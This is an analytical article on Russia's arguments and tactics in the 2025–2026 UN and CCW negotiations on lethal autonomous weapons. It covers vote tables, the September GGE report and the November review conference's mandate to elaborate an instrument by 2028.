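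Russia's second argument is that states must agree on terms first. In its June 2026 working paper, the Russian Federation called it premature to discuss restrictions on weapons with AI before there is a consensual "basic language". This is reasonable up to a point, as nobody should sign a ban without knowing what it covers. But the language has to be consensual, so Russia can withhold its agreement to a definition and then cite the missing definition as a reason to wait. Even after the Geneva group had agreed on a working definition of LAWS in September, Vorontsov still named terminology in November as one of the main tasks ahead. (A working definition is not a final one, of course, and this one is not Russia's. But treaty negotiators usually settle definitions while they negotiate everything else.)

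Russia's third argument is about where the talks should take place. It wants LAWS to stay in the GGE, and in the June paper it proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, to which all UN members belong, for military AI more broadly. Both bodies decide by consensus. Russia rejected the Conference on Disarmament, which has been deadlocked for years, and a new UN working group, which it said the UN could not afford.

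Russia is open to some treaties on new technology. In the same speech of October 2025, Vorontsov said Russia wanted to discuss legally binding agreements on information security. Russia had started that process itself, whereas other governments would write most of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

There is a better defence of the forum than the one Russia usually gives, which is that a treaty does little if the main producers stay out. Governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions left the CCW and concluded their own treaty in 2008, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined it. Critics draw the opposite lesson from the same history. As the Guardian pointed out in November, the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, so keeping the subject there may mean that nothing happens. (That count leaves out a 2003 protocol on clearing up unexploded ordnance.)

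### Whose idea is "responsible" AI?

Russia objects that "responsible" military AI is a subjective concept, and it also attacks the motives behind it. In the June paper, its diplomats claimed that the concept would give a certain group of countries "complete freedom of action" while holding back those the group considers undesirable. Postnikov told Interfax in October that a narrow group of Western states wants to lock in its lead.

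Russia objects most to the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the June paper describes as destructive. Vorontsov complained that a few states reach understandings there behind closed doors and then ask everyone else to approve them.

The latest summit does not fit well with Russia's claim that such declarations protect the Western lead. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reports that officials from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, in February to consider a non-binding declaration of 20 points, including human oversight of AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. By the widely reported count, only 35 of them signed. The United States, which has the biggest lead, did not sign, so it apparently did not want any protection the declaration offered. Russia also lists training among its own methods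 of human control. Its complaint about procedure is stronger, because the 35 governments that signed do not speak for the other UN members.

### Four votes in New York

Since 2023 the UN General Assembly has voted every year on a resolution about autonomous weapons, and Russia has voted against it each time. States vote first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and again in the full Assembly in December, so there are two sets of figures. The table gives the committee votes, using the commonly published counts for the first three years.

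| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The full Assembly voted 152–4–11 in 2023 and 166–3–15 in 2024. The 2026 figures come from an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, which attributes them to the General Assembly in October, but given the month they are almost certainly the committee's. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* names the same three opponents for 2024 but wrongly calls that year's resolution the first.

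Russia voted against the whole draft and against ten of its paragraphs, and gave its reasons in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). Its main objection was that the sponsors wanted to start a parallel discussion in New York and so undermine the GGE. It also opposed "artificial deadlines" and complained that the draft mixed up "lethal autonomous weapons systems" with "autonomous weapons systems", dwelt on dangers, and gave too much weight to ethics and human rights.

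Russia's complaint about mixed terms is fair, because the second term is wider. Its complaint about balance fits the following year's resolution less well, because there the UN General Assembly recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. Russia still voted no. Its fear for the GGE proved exaggerated, since the group reached consensus in 2026 after three years of these resolutions. Pressure from the General Assembly may even have helped the group do so.

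Russia also opposed the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, which the First Committee approved by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The vote was much less lopsided than any on autonomous weapons, where no more than four states have ever sided with Russia.

### What the Geneva group adopted in September

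On the last evening of the GGE's final session, the chair proposed to "stop the clock" and asked delegations to come back at 19:30, according to the United Nations transcript. Stopping the clock keeps the official date unchanged even if a meeting runs past midnight, which explains why accounts differ on the date. The group officially adopted its report on Friday 4 September, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September.

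According to Human Rights Watch, the group affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and its report included restrictions on systems that cannot comply. This is more than Russia wanted to concede in 2025, when it objected to wording about "judgement". But the report is not binding, and it leaves largely open when a human has to exercise control.

Before the adoption, Turkey made a statement for the record that shows how much room the text leaves for interpretation. Its delegate said that paragraph 36(d) does not preclude autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". On that reading, a commander can make the human decision before launch, which is also where Russia places it. Turkey further read every "must" in the text as restating a state's existing duties. Another government could read the same paragraphs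 more strictly. Because the group did not settle the point, Russia and Brazil can each quote the report in defence of their own positions.

The group's cuts are the best support for Postnikov's claim that the report takes full account of Russian priorities. Human Rights Watch, the source for the left column of the table, blames the cuts on "certain states, including Russia and the United States" but doesn't say who asked for which cut.

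| What the group cut | Russia's earlier position |
|---|---|
| References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Objected to all four terms in 2025 |
| A reference to ethical considerations | Called bringing ethics into the dialogue counterproductive in June 2026 |
| International law as a whole, leaving only IHL | Wanted to keep human rights law out |
| References to design and development | Rejects restrictions that impede innovation |

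Every cut matches a written Russian request, so Postnikov had good reason to be pleased. But "full account" is an exaggeration, because the group defined LAWS by what they can do and kept the word "judgement".

The last cut, which removed the development stage, is odd from Russia's point of view. Several of Russia's own eight methods of human control, such as making weapons more reliable, take effect while engineers are still designing and building the weapons, so one would expect it to want that stage in the text. It may have cared more about keeping foreign governments away from its developers.

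Postnikov probably also praised the report to show that the GGE can produce results, which would leave less reason to take the subject elsewhere. He asked for the group to continue through the CCW's next review cycle, from 2027 to 2031.

### Did Russia and the United States remove a human check on targets?

In late September, several news sites reported that the United States and Russia had deleted a requirement for a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike. All these reports are based on one Washington Post article of 26 September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* says the Post relied on three people familiar with the closed talks and on documents it had reviewed. By their account, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, with the UN's cameras off and civil society out of the room. Each delegation had about ten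 legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer the newspaper's questions.

Some outlets changed the claim slightly when they repeated it. Fakti.bg reported that the deleted provision concerned "certain" targets. According to RBC-Ukraine's headline, the two countries ensured that humans will *not* check targets, and its article wrongly describes the talks as being about weapons of mass destruction.

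Human Rights Watch independently confirms the cuts on predictability, reliability and ethics, which makes the Post's account more credible in general. The Human Rights Watch list does not include the human check, so the Post is the only source for that cut. It is plausible, because Reuters reported that Washington had wanted flexibility on human judgement, and Moscow prefers to let each state choose its own forms of control.

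If the claim is accurate, the deletion deprived treaty supporters of an agreed sentence that they could have taken into the next round of talks. It did not release anyone from a duty, because the provision was in a draft of a non-binding text.

### The review conference of 16–21 November

When the seventh review conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. Without agreement on this, the conference had no agenda. Its president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, halted the meeting before noon and was still trying to resolve the dispute six hours later. AFP quotes the Russian delegate as promising Moscow's "full, positive and constructive support".

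The Insider, a Russian news site summarising the Guardian, reports that Russia accused the EU of politicising the talks. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its weapons in Ukraine. Neither side offered much proof of the other's motives. The dispute also affected other states. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, another summary of the Guardian, reports that the Egyptian delegation shouted at the president on the last day because the talks had excluded several states that are not members of the CCW.

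Delegations came with very different proposals:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted negotiations on a protocol, to be finished within a year.
- The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.
- France looked for support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.
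- Russia wanted the GGE to keep talking, about terminology, about how existing law applies, and about ensuring human control.

Support for a treaty had grown quickly. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules in September, and Stop Killer Robots' own tally had reached 98 by the middle of the conference, judging by the title of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That would have been enough under a different decision rule, but under the consensus rule it only strengthened the majority's argument.

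Head Topics reports that on Thursday the Russian delegation repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, some of them in passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. Head Topics is an aggregator and reported, before the final deal, that the talks had collapsed, so it is not the best source. The delegates worked through Friday night and finished at about five on Saturday morning.

### What the new mandate requires

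The conference told states to "elaborate" an instrument on LAWS by 2028. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, quotes that verb. RBC-Ukraine and Antena 3, both following the Guardian, add that states must do this "by consensus". Other reports use "develop", including Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which follows the Swiss broadcaster RTS. RTS broadcasts in French, where *élaborer* can mean either, so the two verbs are probably translations of the same word.

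The mandate leaves open a binding treaty but does not require one, although scores of states wanted a commitment to binding rules. Thoni told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", which diplomats associate with treaties, and the conference chose a weaker verb instead.

But the mandate goes further than the previous one, which was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW, 2025). States have now moved from listing elements to writing the instrument itself. Thoni expects the discussions to clarify which weapons can be prohibited under IHL and which can be regulated, a division that closely resembles the outline of a treaty.

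Russia kept the talks in the CCW, preserved the consensus rule and left the question of legal form open. It got less of what it wanted on timing. It had opposed artificial deadlines and hoped to continue the dialogue up to 2031, but the date it accepted is closer to the one year favoured by the seven countries than to the five favoured by Washington. That date could still easily be missed if one government can withhold its consent in 2028 as well.

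Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots described it as a "watered-down mandate".

### Russia, the United States and China

*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding measures; China's position is less clear.

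| | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Accepts it, with each state choosing the form | Says Trump and Xi discussed the need for it; wanted flexible wording on human judgement | Discussed it with the United States, by the American account |
| Binding treaty | Opposed as premature | Opposed; offered a non-binding instrument | Reportedly supportive or open in November |
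| UN vote of October 2026 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM declaration of February 2026 | Rejects the summits | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The American and Russian positions on a treaty are close. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Kommersant that the two countries make similar arguments with different emphasis, and that Washington relies on tests, legal reviews and procedures for using weapons. Postnikov tried to distinguish the two positions. He said that the United States opposes discussing military AI at the UN and categorically rejects any restrictions, but he praised its constructive part in the September report. The two countries also behaved differently, at least in November, when diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had looked for a consensus text. Before the September session, Washington had formally approached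 at least six countries to win support for its view of the draft.

The United States may be loosening its own policy. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January Pentagon memo apparently dropped a requirement about operators' judgement over autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive still required appropriate levels of human judgement, but Trump ordered an update in June, which had not appeared by late September. Outsiders can follow these changes because the directive is public, unlike Russia's 2022 Concept.

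AFP quotes Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations on China's "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Secondhand accounts of the Guardian's reporting list China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to. This is compatible with abstaining in October, especially if China has a narrow protocol in mind. In a 2022 paper, it wanted to prohibit only weapons that combine several extreme features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Such a treaty would restrict China very little. Still, China had left itself room to join a treaty, while Russia had argued that it was too early to even start negotiating one.

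### Obstruction or caution?

Diplomats who took part in the November talks told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately dragged them out and had not acted in good faith. Advocacy groups told the Associated Press much the same. The diplomats are anonymous, and RBC-Ukraine, Antena 3 and The Insider all rely on the Guardian's report, but the agenda was blocked in public.

Russia's defenders mostly answer a different charge, that of opposing rules. Kozyulin says that Russia is not against rules for autonomous weapons as such. It objects to fixing a date for signing a convention before anyone has decided what the convention will contain, and it worries that a ban aimed at "killer robots" would sweep in existing highly automated systems. He compares the plan to the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which in his view states adopted hastily under public pressure and which changed little in practice. (Russia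 never signed that treaty, which is one reason why it changed so little.)

In October, before the conference, Postnikov called the states that want an immediate ban "radically minded" and noted that most of them have no serious programmes of their own. That is roughly true of the seven sponsors, but it has no bearing on whether they are right, since countries without such weapons may well be attacked with them. He also defended the consensus rule as a guarantee that every state's interests count. The rule does benefit Russia. Smaller states have the same veto in theory, but they seldom have ten lawyers who can spend 15 hours using it.

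Russia's scepticism about binding rules is a respectable position shared by several democracies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, and under the consensus rule any member may say no. The procedural charge is harder to answer, because a government that wants careful work on definitions has no obvious reason to spend the first day of a five-day conference on who may listen. In its 2024 statement to the UN, Russia had recommended the GGE over talks in New York partly because the GGE was "inclusive" and open to states outside the CCW and to international entities. Vorontsov, Postnikov and Kozyulin do not explain why the same openness was unacceptable at the review conference two years later.
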